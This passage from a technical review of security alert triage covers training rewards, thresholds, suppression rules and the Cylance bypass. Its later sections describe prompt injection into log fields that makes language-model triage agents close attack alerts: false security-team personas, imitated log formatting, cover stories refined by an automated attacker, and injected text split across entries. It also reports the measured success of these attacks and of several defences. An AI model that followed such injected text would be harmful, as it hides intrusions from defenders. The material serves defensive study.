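Canale hypothesizes that the reward may explain why the model closed more attacks. Testing this directly would require the model's own estimate of p, but the trained models stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer. Canale instead tested it indirectly by making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large. Closing then gives the higher expected reward only when p is below about 15%, so wrongful closures should have fallen if the hypothesis was right. For unseen types, they fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in another.

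The larger penalty had less effect on training than its size suggests. The training method, GRPO, compares eight answers to the same alert and rescales their rewards. If the eight consist only of closures and reviews, rescaling cancels out the size of the penalty. Also, only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups of answers in each run had differences in reward that the model could learn from. Another possibility is that reinforcement learning moves the model towards a particular closure rate from either direction, which would fit both the rise from 11% and the fall from 27%.

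The model learned to state a confidence of 0.9 every time because every answer in its supervised training data did. A rule that allowed closures only at a confidence of 0.9 or more would have blocked none of its mistakes.

### Changing the procedure or the model

A step meant to make triage safer can make it less safe. Tsegai and colleagues tested five designs, including Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions to check its first verdict. The check corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 correct ones. The design escalated 121 of the 225 attack alerts before the check and only 67 after it.

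The researchers then built AIDA, a system that divides the work among separate agents. One gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. A second challenges that verdict using only the evidence, without seeing the first agent's reasoning. A third makes the final decision, and may close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the search has been thorough. With the same underlying model and the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for the best earlier design. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, slightly more than the 18.0% that came from the attack.

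But the test alerts were unusually easy to separate. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules that respond to web server errors, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. Most of the harmless alerts concerned successful email logins, routine encrypted connections and generic network events. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have missed five attack alerts, or 2.2%, with no false alarms. AIDA did not have this information, so its task was harder. Still, the test is mainly evidence about scans of websites. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that came from other activity.

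A second simulation included password cracking and data theft. AIDA missed one of its 20 attack alerts, which is encouraging but a small sample.

Results also depended heavily on the model inside AIDA. Tsegai and colleagues ran the same procedure with five open models on 300 of the alerts, 54 of which came from the attack. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

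| Model | Miss rate | Share of escalated alerts that were attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B | 0% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 7% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 10% |

The largest model missed far more attack alerts than a model less than a tenth of its size, so size is a poor basis for choosing a replacement. A new model can also match the old one's overall score and still miss attacks that the old one caught. Qwen3.5 9B and GPT-4.1, the model in the main test, missed the same number of attack alerts and raised the same number of false alarms, but they disagreed on two alerts.

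### Uneven errors and scarce examples

One setting can also make a system more likely to escalate alerts about some attacks than about others. The agent in *SIR-Bench*, which Amazon Web Services tested on 794 simulated incidents in cloud systems, missed misconfigurations far more often than password guessing. It also correctly dismissed more of the harmless alerts about misconfigurations, 83% compared with 61% for password guessing. It seems to have leaned towards closing alerts about misconfigurations and escalating those about password guessing. The dismissal rates are only a rough guide, because the four category figures average about 69%, but the paper reports 73.4% overall.

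Unevenness can begin with the data a system learns from. In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025) studied DeepCASE, a system that groups alerts by the events that preceded them. Analysts label each group, and new alerts that fit a group get its label. The researchers used 24.5 million alerts from about five weeks at an educational institution. None came from a security incident, so they added 616 alerts by replaying ten successful attacks.

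They then removed noisy rules to different degrees and compared DeepCASE's performance on the resulting alerts. The imbalance between attack alerts and harmless ones had the largest effect, more than 20 times that of the next factor, the variety of preceding events. They could not fully separate this imbalance from the related difference in how often each kind of alert occurred. To give DeepCASE attacks to learn from, they also copied some attack examples from the test data into the training data, so its absolute scores are probably too high.

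The problem did not show in some summary scores. One that weighted all alerts equally barely changed even when performance on attack alerts changed considerably. Removing noisy rules improved DeepCASE's results and cut irrelevant alerts by 99.6%. Careful tuning can therefore make later triage safer, but it can also remove the only rule that would have detected an attack.

### Guarantees on the miss rate

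Some statistical methods choose a threshold that comes with a guaranteed limit on the miss rate. One is conformal risk control, set out in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). A team collects n alerts that it knows came from attacks, and counts how many of them each possible threshold would close. It then picks the threshold that closes the most alerts overall while satisfying:

(attack alerts closed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target miss rate

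The 1 added to the top of the fraction allows for the worst case, in which the system misses the next attack alert. With 999 attack alerts and a target of 1%, the threshold can close at most nine of them. With fewer than 99 attack alerts, no threshold that closes anything can meet the target, even if it closes none of the attack alerts in the sample.

The method works with any model, however poorly calibrated, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that it needs two assumptions. Making the threshold stricter must never increase the number of misses, and the old and new alerts must be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

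Even then, the guarantee is an average over all the samples the team could have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold with a higher miss rate. In *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, Li (2026) applied the method to software that either names the technique behind an attack alert or leaves the alert to an analyst. The measured error rate met the target in 90.3% of the configurations tested. Li also points out that software can meet such a target by never acting, or by acting on 1% of alerts and getting every one wrong. A team therefore also needs to know how many alerts the software acts on and how often those decisions are wrong.

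Other methods keep the error rate for one class below a limit with high probability, as *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes. They need many labelled examples, and more if the team compares many candidate policies. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) applied such a method to hospital alarms with a 5% limit. The system silenced 1.5% of genuine alarms, and the limit held in most tests. The researchers could certify a policy in only one of 15 test rounds, but this rose to eight when they first narrowed down the candidates using separate data.

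The guarantee covers all attack alerts together, so a system can meet a 1% target while closing every alert of a rare type. A separate guarantee for each type would require at least 99 labelled attack alerts of that type. Few organisations have that many, and alerts from a single attack are a poor substitute for alerts from many different attacks.

The guarantee also stops holding when the alerts change. Canale trained a classifier on three months of harmless and malicious files and tested it on files from the next eleven months. It still ranked malicious files above harmless ones very well, but a threshold meant to give a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gave 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Malware from families missing from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total, and the classifier detected 70% to 96% of it, compared with 97% to 99% for known families. A new model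 version has a similar effect, because its scores may not mean the same as those used to set the threshold.

Attackers deliberately break the assumption. Kisielewicz and colleagues cite research showing that a conformal threshold for intrusion detection loses its guarantee when attackers alter their traffic. Attackers who discover which kind of attack the system always misses may not need to alter their traffic.

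## Suppression rules that are too broad or outlive their reason

Teams also shorten their queues without changing a model, by writing suppression rules for activity that keeps causing false alarms. Such a rule is often correct when it is written, but it becomes dangerous if it covers more than the activity that prompted it or stays in force after that activity has stopped.

### How backup software can hide a theft

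Suppose a company has 300 laptops that run backup software every evening. One detection rule raises an alert when a program sends an unusually large number of files to another computer, which could mean somebody is stealing them. The backup software also sends that many files, so the rule raises 300 alerts every evening.

In March an analyst checks the alerts, finds that the backup software caused all of them, and adds an exclusion for any program with that software's filename. The next January the company switches to a service that backs up files directly from cloud storage and uninstalls the old software, but nobody removes the exclusion. In June an intruder who has stolen 12 employees' passwords uses a program with the excluded filename to copy the files on their laptops. Because of the exclusion, the rule raises none of the 12 alerts it would otherwise have raised.

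The analyst was right about the backup software, but the exclusion identified it by filename. Anyone can give any program that name, so the exclusion could have hidden the same theft from the day it took effect. By June, it had also stopped saving the analysts any work.

### What suppressed alerts leave behind

How much the company could reconstruct later depends on the type of suppression.

| Type of suppression | Alert records that remain | Where an investigator could find the theft |
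|---|---|---|
| Exclusion in a detection rule | None | Original logs, if the company kept them |
| Time-limited grouping of repeats | One alert per group | The group's alert or the original logs |
| Automatic closing of finished alerts | Every alert, marked as closed | The closed alerts |
| Hiding of finished alerts | Depends on the product | Possibly only the original logs |
| Central filter over many rules | None from any rule it covers | Original logs, if the company kept them |

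Elastic's *Reduce noise and false positives* advises customers to use exclusions, which Elastic calls exceptions, only for activity that is never relevant, because the software creates no alert record for excluded activity. If the company in the example keeps logs for 90 days and discovers the theft in October, it will find no record of the theft. A bad exclusion also leaves the miss rate unchanged, because there was no alert to close.

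Google's *Configure alert suppression* explains that exclusions in the company's SIEM stay active until someone disables them. Before creating one, a team can test how many detections it would have removed over the past 30 days. This helps predict the workload, but it's a poor test of safety, because an exclusion for the backup program's filename and a much stricter one for the genuine program would both have removed 300 alerts an evening.

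Time-limited grouping raises an alert for the first event and holds back repeats for a set period. Which events it holds back depends on what counts as a repeat. If the company grouped alerts by laptop for 24 hours, each evening's backup would raise one alert, and data theft from the same laptop that night would be held back as a repeat. Grouping by laptop and program would raise a separate alert for the theft, unless the intruder's program had the same name as the backup program.

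According to Elastic's *Suppress detection alerts*, an analyst can open all the events in a group for some rule types, but for most types only the events behind the first alert are attached. By default, closing the alert ends the grouping, so the next matching event raises a new alert. Google sets no maximum suppression period, so a team could hold back repeat alerts for years.

Microsoft's Defender products can either resolve alerts automatically or hide them. According to Microsoft, automatically resolved alerts stay in the resolved part of the queue and on the machine's timeline, while hidden alerts are suppressed throughout the system. The security company WithSecure closes detections that match a suppression rule but keeps them as long as other incidents. Its portal flags suppression rules that nobody has updated for 30 or 90 days, but it cannot automatically check whether a rule still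 matches what its author intended.

A suppression rule can also affect a whole incident, meaning a set of related alerts. Palo Alto Networks' *Add an alert exclusion rule* (2024) describes a rule that removes matching alerts from incidents and search results. If the rule covers every alert in an incident, the software marks the incident as a resolved false positive and emails the person responsible for it, if any. Customers can also apply the rule to past alerts, which stay excluded even if the customer deletes the rule.

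An exclusion can suppress the most alerts when it is in a central filter. Sigma, the rule format that SigmaHQ uses, gained filters in August 2024. Graylog's *Sigma Specification 2.0* describes them as a way to write an exclusion once and apply it across the whole environment. Pukaliak's *Filters* documents a product from the company SOC Prime that discards matching events before comparing them with any detection rule. If the analyst had put the backup program's filename in such a filter, the intruder's program could also have collected passwords or scanned the network without an alert. When one alert is wrongly closed, the attack can often still be detected through its other alerts, but a central filter can remove those too.

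### Breadth and privilege

How much an exclusion gives away depends on how much activity meets its conditions and on how hard it is to meet them deliberately.

Elastic's example exception applies only when an event comes from both a particular deployment server and that server's service account, so the rule still raises an alert if somebody uses the account from another machine. In Google's product, adding a separate condition narrows an exclusion because an event must match both conditions. Adding a value to an existing condition usually widens the exclusion because an event can match either value, so one broad value makes that condition easy to meet.

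Any user can choose a filename, but normally only an administrator can put a program in a folder that the operating system protects. The analyst could have limited the exclusion to the backup program's exact location in a protected folder and to the account that ran the backups. An intruder with 12 ordinary employees' passwords could not have met either condition, even after the company had removed the software. The narrower exclusion would need upkeep, because all 300 alerts would come back if an update moved the program.

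A protected location offers less protection if the exclusion covers the whole folder, because an intruder who gains administrator rights can add any program to the folder and the exclusion will cover it.

An exclusion is harder to judge when the detection rule is secret. Kaspersky's *Exclusions in a Sigma rule* explains that customers can add exclusions to the rules the company supplies but cannot read their trigger conditions, which are Kaspersky's intellectual property. A customer can see which past alerts an exclusion would have removed, but not what else the rule was meant to detect.

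### The Exclusion Ratchet

The best evidence on how exclusions age comes from *The Exclusion Ratchet* (August 2026). Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to the SigmaHQ collection, including 8,234 revisions that altered the detection logic of 2,355 rules.

They compared the versions before and after each revision with a fixed test. A revision counted as adding an exclusion if it met both of these conditions:

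- The rule had more exclusion conditions than before, or the same number with more values listed in them.
- The rule had no more conditions describing what it looks for.

The count of listed values matters because maintainers often add one more program to an existing list. That changes which events raise alerts but not the structure of the rule. Of the 1,642 added exclusions that the test found, 503 were additions to an existing list.

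To check the test, Dhananjeyan labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' explanations, and could not decide 27 of them. Of the 58 flagged revisions he could decide, 48 had added an exclusion (83%, 95% confidence interval 71% to 90%). The paper estimates that the test finds about 91% of all added exclusions. The maintainers' notes offer some independent support. Terms such as "false positive" and "benign" appeared in 31% of the notes on flagged revisions that the researchers could match, compared with 3% for revisions that neither added nor withdrew exclusions.

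The test found 304 withdrawals, so maintainers added exclusions 5.4 times as often as they withdrew them. Removing the estimated false positives leaves about 1,359 additions and lowers the ratio to 4.5. The true ratio could also be higher, because the hand check did not measure how many apparent withdrawals were real. In one rule that the researchers traced in detail, all three apparent withdrawals were only spelling changes.

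The pattern extends beyond a few busy rules. Of 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended with more and 37 with fewer. The average rule's net gain rose from less than 0.1 exclusions in the early years to about 0.57 by 2026.

The researchers estimated how long exclusions last using the Kaplan–Meier method, which accounts for exclusions still in place when the study ended. They estimated that 96.6% of exclusions remain after a month, 89.9% after a year and 86.7% after three years. These figures may be slightly too low, because the removal of one exclusion can be counted as the removal of another in the same rule.

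About three quarters of the removals happened within a year. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that later reviews are rare because people review a rule when it produces alerts, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would have prompted its review. This is plausible but untested. Exclusions that are still justified would also be expected to last, and rule text alone is not enough to distinguish them from forgotten ones. With an expiry date, someone would at least have to decide whether to renew the exclusion.

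The researchers found no sign that maintainers treated exclusions differently on rules with no substitute, where more care might be expected. They used the rules' labels from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to find techniques that only one rule covered. Of 71 exclusions on such rules, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on other rules. The survival curves did not differ significantly (p = 0.49), but with only eight removals in the smaller group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

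### Which exclusions an attacker could use

Many exclusions identify a program or file by its name or location. The researchers classified 5,336 such values and found that 64.1% could be matched without special privileges, while 33.0% required permission to write to a protected folder. They also distinguished values that name one file from those that cover a whole folder or a broad pattern.

| | Specific file | Folder or broad pattern |
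|---|---|---|
| No special privileges needed | 50.5% | 12.3% |
| Privileges needed | 18.4% | 13.3% |

The remaining 5.5% fall outside these four groups. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran would start a review with the 12.3% (657 values) that are both broad and open to any user, and leave alone the 18.4% that are narrow and require privileges.

The 64.1% refers to individual values, and some exclusions combine a value with other conditions that the classification does not account for. The share of complete exclusions that any user could satisfy may therefore be lower. The study also does not show that any attacker has used such an exclusion.

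One SigmaHQ rule resembles the backup example. It detects programs that load a Windows component for handling disk snapshots, which backup software does routinely and ransomware does just before encrypting files. Maintainers have added 27 exclusions to the rule, and 24 remain. For the first 15 months, each exclusion named a specific program. In October 2022 the maintainers added exclusions for whole folders, and in a comment they asked users to replace one of these with the exact applications they run. That exclusion was unchanged three and a half years later, and anyone who installs the rule without reading the comment gets the broad version.

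Maintainers sometimes tighten exclusions. One revision changed three of five filename-based exclusions to use full file paths and removed the other two.

### Revisions that widen rules

Rules can gain exclusions without detecting less overall. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, studied 6,859 rules from SigmaHQ and a collection run by the software company Splunk. Maintainers had revised the detection logic of about 56% of them. The researchers had GPT-5 label the purpose of each revision, and checked the labels mainly for consistency with one another and with a separate analysis of rule structure. GPT-5 labeled 41% of SigmaHQ revisions as expanding coverage and 30% as reducing false positives. About 30% of the SigmaHQ rules with revised detection logic had switched between the two aims at some point.

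Some rules need more exclusions as they detect more. Long and Evans describe one that looks for sensitive programs running under a false name. Each time maintainers add a program to watch for, they must also exclude its genuine copy. The test in *The Exclusion Ratchet* would classify many such revisions as pure narrowing, because it counts values in exclusion lists but not in detection lists. This may have caused some of the false positives in the hand check.

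Long and Evans also found 383 cases in SigmaHQ in which the next revision restored a rule's previous structure, after a median of 114.5 hours. That median includes only changes that someone reversed, so it does not measure how quickly maintainers correct mistakes in general, and an exclusion that has stood since 2021 does not affect it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* follows exclusions from the day someone adds them, whether or not anyone removes them.

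### Public rules and private deployments

Attackers can also evade rules without using an exclusion. Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *You Cannot Escape Me*, analysed 292 SigmaHQ rules for Windows. They fully evaded 110 rules and partly evaded another 19 (44% in total) by rewriting commands without changing what they did.

Uetz and colleagues ran the evasions on a Windows 10 test system, and the evasions targeted the text that rules look for rather than the exclusions. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran nevertheless cite this result as proof that gaps in rules are exploitable in a live company network. The company network in the study, which had more than 50,000 users, supplied ordinary events for testing AMIDES, Uetz and colleagues' system for detecting activity that resembles a rule's target without matching it. AMIDES caught 70% of 512 evasions with no false alarms. The study shows that many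 public rules are easy to avoid, but it gives little evidence of how much exclusions add to the problem.

A public collection also cannot show what happens to its rules inside an organisation. SigmaHQ's maintainers respond to reports from many environments, whereas a company's own team might delete an exclusion, add fifty more or switch the rule off. The collection does not record how many alerts an exclusion stops, whether the excluded software is installed, or whether an intruder has exploited the exclusion. Organisations rarely publish their own rules because doing so would reveal what they can and cannot detect. The findings apply most directly to organisations that install SigmaHQ's rules with few changes and so inherit exclusions for software they may never have used.

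A private SOC may suppress alerts more bluntly. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) examined a commercial SOC's network detection rules and about 30 million alerts from two of its customers over 390 days. The SOC had switched off some noisy rules entirely. Most of its publicly available and purchased rules appeared to use no exceptions or limits on repeated alerts, and rules without these limits caused significantly more work.

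The SOC recorded 42 incidents in that time and, based on its dealings with customers, believed it had missed none. This is weak evidence that the suppressions were safe, because customers can only complain about intrusions that someone has noticed.

### Severity cut-offs

The broadest common suppression rule is a severity cut-off, where a team closes or ignores every alert that its security tools rate below a certain severity. The cut-off applies to alerts from every detection rule, including those for activity that nobody has investigated, whereas an exclusion for backup software is at least based on a finding that the software is harmless.

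*Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026) reports the security company Intezer's analysis of more than 25 million alerts from its customers. Nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with alerts labelled low-severity or informational, which Intezer estimates is about 50 real threats a year for an organisation with 450,000 alerts. Schonberg works in product marketing at Intezer, which sells a system that investigates every alert, and that system triaged the alerts in the study.

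If 50 threats are 1% of the total, the organisation has about 5,000 confirmed incidents a year, or more than one for every 100 alerts. At the supercomputing centre, one alert in 10,000 came from a true attack, so Intezer is probably counting many events that are less serious. An article in The Hacker News describes the yearly total as 1% of 450,000 alerts, but that would be 4,500.

Schonberg also writes that 1.9% of low-severity and informational alerts from laptops, servers and other endpoints were real incidents. If so, a cut-off would cost more than it saves even if only one wrongful closure in 100 led to a $1 million loss, because 1.9% is well above the 0.2% limit calculated earlier for closing an alert unread in that case. But The Hacker News reports that Intezer's verdicts are 98% accurate, so mistaken verdicts on harmless alerts could account for much of the 1.9%.

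A severity cut-off loses every attack that raises only low-severity alerts, although losing 1% of incidents looks good compared with the triage systems in earlier sections.

In February 2026, Microsoft introduced a more selective version, with 12 built-in rules for particular types of low-severity and informational email alerts, including employees' reports of suspected malware or phishing (*New Built-in Alert Tuning Rules optimize your incident and alert queues*, 2026). Customers could opt out from January 25 to February 5, before the rules took effect, and can still disable them at any time. For some types of alert, the software investigates immediately and reopens the alert if a person needs to see it. A later set of rules turns some alerts from individual machines into "behavior" records, which stay out of the queue but remain searchable, according to Microsoft. As with Elastic's built-in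 workflow, a mistake in one of these rules could affect many organisations at once.

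## Attacker-written input and poisoned training data

Thresholds, models and suppression rules can hide an attack by accident, but attackers can also deliberately cause alerts to be wrongly closed, because they write some of the text that triage software reads. A web server logs the address each visitor requests, the browser name sent with the request and any username the visitor tries. If an intruder takes over a laptop, its logs will contain file names and commands that the intruder chose.

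Triage software has to read these fields because they often hold the best evidence of an attack. Attackers also don't need a special way to deliver misleading text. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a request probing a website for weaknesses is logged anyway and can carry text meant for the model.

Text that fools a model may work on every similar alert, and at every customer whose vendor uses the same model with the same instructions, whereas an attacker who fools one analyst has to start again with the next. An attacker who buys the product can also test text on their own copy until something works, without raising any alerts at the intended victim.

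Attackers can add a feature to an attack that causes the model to classify it as harmless, write text that manipulates a language model when it processes an alert, or plant false examples in the system's training data. Researchers have demonstrated the first two on working security software, but the evidence for the third is more indirect.

### The Cylance bypass

CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product that relied mainly on machine learning. It blocked files rather than closing alerts, but it used the same kind of scoring model as many triage systems. A neural network combined about 7,000 features of a file into a score from −1,000 for the most malicious files to 1,000 for the most harmless.

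Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) showed that Cylance's antivirus model had a strong bias towards one video game. The company's researchers bought a copy of the product and found that text typical of the game raised a file's score enough to outweigh almost everything else about the file. When they added the text to a malicious program, the product usually classified the program as harmless, even though it behaved as before. The score of WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019).

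The bias may have begun as an attempt to reduce false alarms. The product could override the model's verdict for a list of a few dozen program families, including the game. Skylight Cyber suspected that Cylance had added the game to this list and later retrained the model to recognise it as harmless. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, told Vice it was "entirely possible" that the company had given too much weight to signs that a file was good.

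The text worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019. Skylight Cyber then tried it on 384 more malicious files, and published accounts give different results:

- SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reports a success rate of over 83%, and Vice about 84%. Both fit 321 or 322 files.
- Skylight Cyber's summary says close to 90%. This refers to a second test, in which the researchers added the text several times and got 88.54% of the files, or 340, past the model.

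The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a bypass rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's own tests. Even the lower rate would be a serious failure, because an attacker with three malicious programs, each with an independent 50% chance of evading detection, would get at least one past the product 87.5% of the time.

BlackBerry (2019), which had bought Cylance that year, replied that this was not a universal bypass because it affected only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. But Skylight Cyber had also run modified programs on machines protected by the product, and no other component stopped them.

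BlackBerry added checks for tampering to the software that extracts features from a file, changed the model to detect when some features carry disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Skylight Cyber had published its findings on 18 July 2019 without warning the company, and from 21 July products that connected to Cylance's servers received the update automatically. The central model had let attackers exploit one flaw everywhere, but it also let BlackBerry repair it quickly.

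The repair had not reached every user by 7 September, when Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. That month, BlackBerry's *bypass remediation independently validated* (2019) announced that the testing company SE Labs had tested the updated business product at BlackBerry's request. It said SE Labs had tried the original technique and some additional ones, and the product had detected every variation. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop Skylight Cyber's particular text, but thought the remaining features almost certainly allowed other tampering. It advised customers to add a different kind of detection.

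### Misleading signs of innocence in newer models

Later tests suggest that a weakness as large as Cylance's is avoidable. Canale tried published evasion methods on MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. Adding random or harmless content got at most 1% of malicious files past it. When the attacker had full access to the model and added 10 kilobytes of content calculated to mislead it, 16.8% of the files evaded detection.

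Models still learn shortcuts. Canale trained one on the headers of macOS programs, the part of a file that describes its format. In the first test, the model had a 99.9% probability of ranking a random malicious file above a random harmless one. The malware in that test shared a format that packages a program for more than one type of processor. When the malware no longer used that format, the probability fell to 54%, barely better than chance. The model had apparently learned to recognise the packaging, which malware authors can easily change.

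One defence is to prevent harmless features from offsetting suspicious ones. In a system that adds up evidence, as Cylance's did, enough harmless content can outweigh malicious content. Carbon Filter requires all 28 of an alert's features to look normal, so an extra harmless feature cannot make up for a suspicious one. However, a harmless alert with one unusual feature stays in the queue, and an attacker who can make every feature look normal will still get through.

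### False authority in log records

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the log records it has to assess as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish between them. Placing text in that stream to change the model's behaviour is called prompt injection.

Pandey and Bhujang tested this kind of attack on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model's three tasks were to label log records as malicious or benign, summarise them and recommend a response. Each test used 120 synthetic records of attacks, and the researchers added one of four kinds of text to them: a direct order, a false claim to be a member of the security team, an imitation of the log's own formatting, or an order disguised as encoded data.

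The model never labelled an attack benign in response to direct or disguised orders. False personas led it to label 68% of the attacks benign when it had no defences. The results for direct orders indicate that the model could recognise the attacks and that the false personas changed its answers.

The researchers then compared three defences. The table gives the average success rate over all tasks and kinds of text, and the rates for the kind of text that worked best on labels and the kind that worked best on summaries.

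| Defence | Average | Best attack on labels | Best attack on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% |
| Marking log fields as untrusted data | 17.3% | 17% | 75% |
| Marking, plus a filter for suspicious phrases | 13.2% | 22% | 35% |
| Marking, plus a fixed set of permitted answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% |

Restricting the model to permitted answers gave the lowest average attack success rate, but it was the worst of the three defences for automatic closure, because an attacker will use the text that works best. Against labels, false personas succeeded 33% of the time with this defence and 15% with marking alone. Pandey and Bhujang explain that the restriction applies after the model has read the false claim, so it limits how the model can express a mistaken judgement but doesn't prevent the mistake.

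Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. Without defences, imitation formatting succeeded 96% of the time. In these cases the model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but it never explicitly called the attack benign. Software that only checked for a benign label would have missed every case, and an analyst who reviewed the model's closures by reading its summaries could miss them too.

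Attack lists also go out of date. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulated analyst based on earlier published results. It predicted that direct orders would fool an undefended model 92% of the time when it labelled records, but the real figure was 0%. A team that tested its triage system only with direct orders could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) found much higher success rates. They tested three production language models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them hostile. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and up to 88.2%. These figures are not miss rates for triage, because hiding activity was only one of four aims, alongside creating false alarms, extracting information and taking control of the model's output.

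When the researchers split the hostile text across several log entries, it still succeeded 76.4% of the time. Splitting the text defeats filters that inspect one entry at a time, because no single entry contains all of it. Input filtering, firmer instructions and output checks together cut successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded. These two figures are consistent if the reduction was measured from the highest success rate, 88.2%, rather than the average.

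### Cover stories

Canale's simulated company provides the best test of an attacker who learns from failure. He first added fixed pieces of text that resembled instructions, but they hardly worked. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed one case because of them, and Gemini 4 closed none.

He then had a small language model play the attacker. It wrote text for fields that a real attacker could control, such as a command or the justification for a request. After each attempt, it saw only the verdict and tried again. The successful texts were plausible work-related excuses for the activity, not instructions.

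| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases closed without added text | 19 of 46 | 4 of 28 |
| Share of the rest closed at the first attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Share of the rest closed after further attempts | 56% (within eight) | 17% (within four) |
| The same, with a fixed limit on what the model may close | 30% | 8% |

Flash-lite closed about 34 of its 46 cases, or 74%, with or without an excuse. Gemini 4 closed about eight of 28, or 29%. The comparison is rough because the attacker had fewer attempts against Gemini 4 and the number of cases differed, but the newer model resisted better.

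Repeated attempts helped the attacker less than simple probability would suggest. If each attempt against flash-lite had an independent 22% chance of success, about 86% of the cases would have closed within eight attempts. Only 56% did, which suggests that some alerts contained evidence this attacker could not explain away. A more capable attacker might do better, but real intruders rarely see the verdict on each attempt unless they have their own copy of the system.

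Canale had told both models to treat every field as untrusted data. That helps against commands, which don't belong in a log. It helps less against false excuses, because administrators also use logs to record why they need unusual access. A filter strict enough to remove false excuses would also remove true ones, and analysts would have more harmless alerts to read.

A better defence is to check the excuse against a record that the attacker cannot edit. If a command mentions approved maintenance, the software can look for the approval in the system where managers record it. This check does not help when the excuse is something nobody records, or when the intruder has stolen an account that can create approvals.

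The same concern applies to Tsegai and colleagues' AIDA, which may close an alert when it finds positive evidence of a harmless cause, because an attacker's cover story looks like such evidence. Pandey and Bhujang recommend tracking the source of each field and making the model cite the fields that support a benign verdict. Software could then refuse to close an alert if the only support came from text the attacker might have written.

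Attacker-written text is also less likely to hide an attack that raises several alerts. Canale gave the attacker four attempts at each of seven attacks against his complete detection system, which had fixed limits on closing alerts and raised alerts about related users and machines. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of the attacks, but both had another alert that the attacker's text could not reach, so no attack was missed. With only seven attacks tested, the true rate of missed attacks could still be as high as about 35%.

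### Differences between models and instructions

The success rate of injected text varies widely by model. *LogJack* (2026) tested eight models as agents that read cloud logs to find and repair faults, and the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. These agents were not triaging alerts, and the injected text was meant to make them run commands. That difference matters because Canale's results show that a model that rejects every command may still accept an attacker's false explanation for suspicious activity.

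The wording of an analyst's request can affect an attack's success as much as the choice of model. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima used hostile text to try to hide malicious items from agents that investigate compromised computers. He varied the wording of the analyst's request and ran 50 trials with each combination of model and request. With Qwen3-235B, the hostile text never succeeded when the analyst set out the steps and asked for an answer in a fixed structure with reasons. It succeeded every time with two shorter requests and 98% of the time with a casual one.

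The strict request also reduced the success rate to 0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but only to 12% for gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open model. Nakajima attributes the reduction to the fixed structure, but the request also told the agent what suspicious signs to look for, which may have helped and could explain why Pandey and Bhujang's permitted answers worked less well. A result of 0 out of 50 is still compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

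When analysts type their own questions, the protection therefore varies from one question to the next. A vendor can remove that variation by fixing the wording for all customers, but text that defeats the fixed wording is then more likely to work against all of them.

Laboratory tests usually give the hostile text directly to the model. In a company, the text first passes through software that shortens, reformats or drops parts of log records. In *Poisoning the SOC*, presented at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, Seymour examined this in a real enterprise system. He catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that reach a SIEM and tested whether text in each one reached and steered the agents that used the SIEM. The impacts he lists include suppressed detections, decoy investigations, analyses that never finish and actions that the attacker directs through the agent's tools.

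Attackers have begun to try this outside the laboratory. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found scripts on its platform containing text meant to manipulate its detection systems. LevelBlue, a security company, showed that text in Windows event logs could manipulate a Microsoft product's summaries, but Microsoft decided the problem did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing.

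### How closures become training data

A misleading log record affects the alert that contains it, but a misleading closure can also affect later alerts, because many triage systems learn from analysts' past decisions. When an analyst closes an alert as a false positive, the system stores the closure as an example of harmless activity. A classifier may train on it, a scoring system may use it to calculate how often analysts escalate similar alerts, and a language model may receive it as context.

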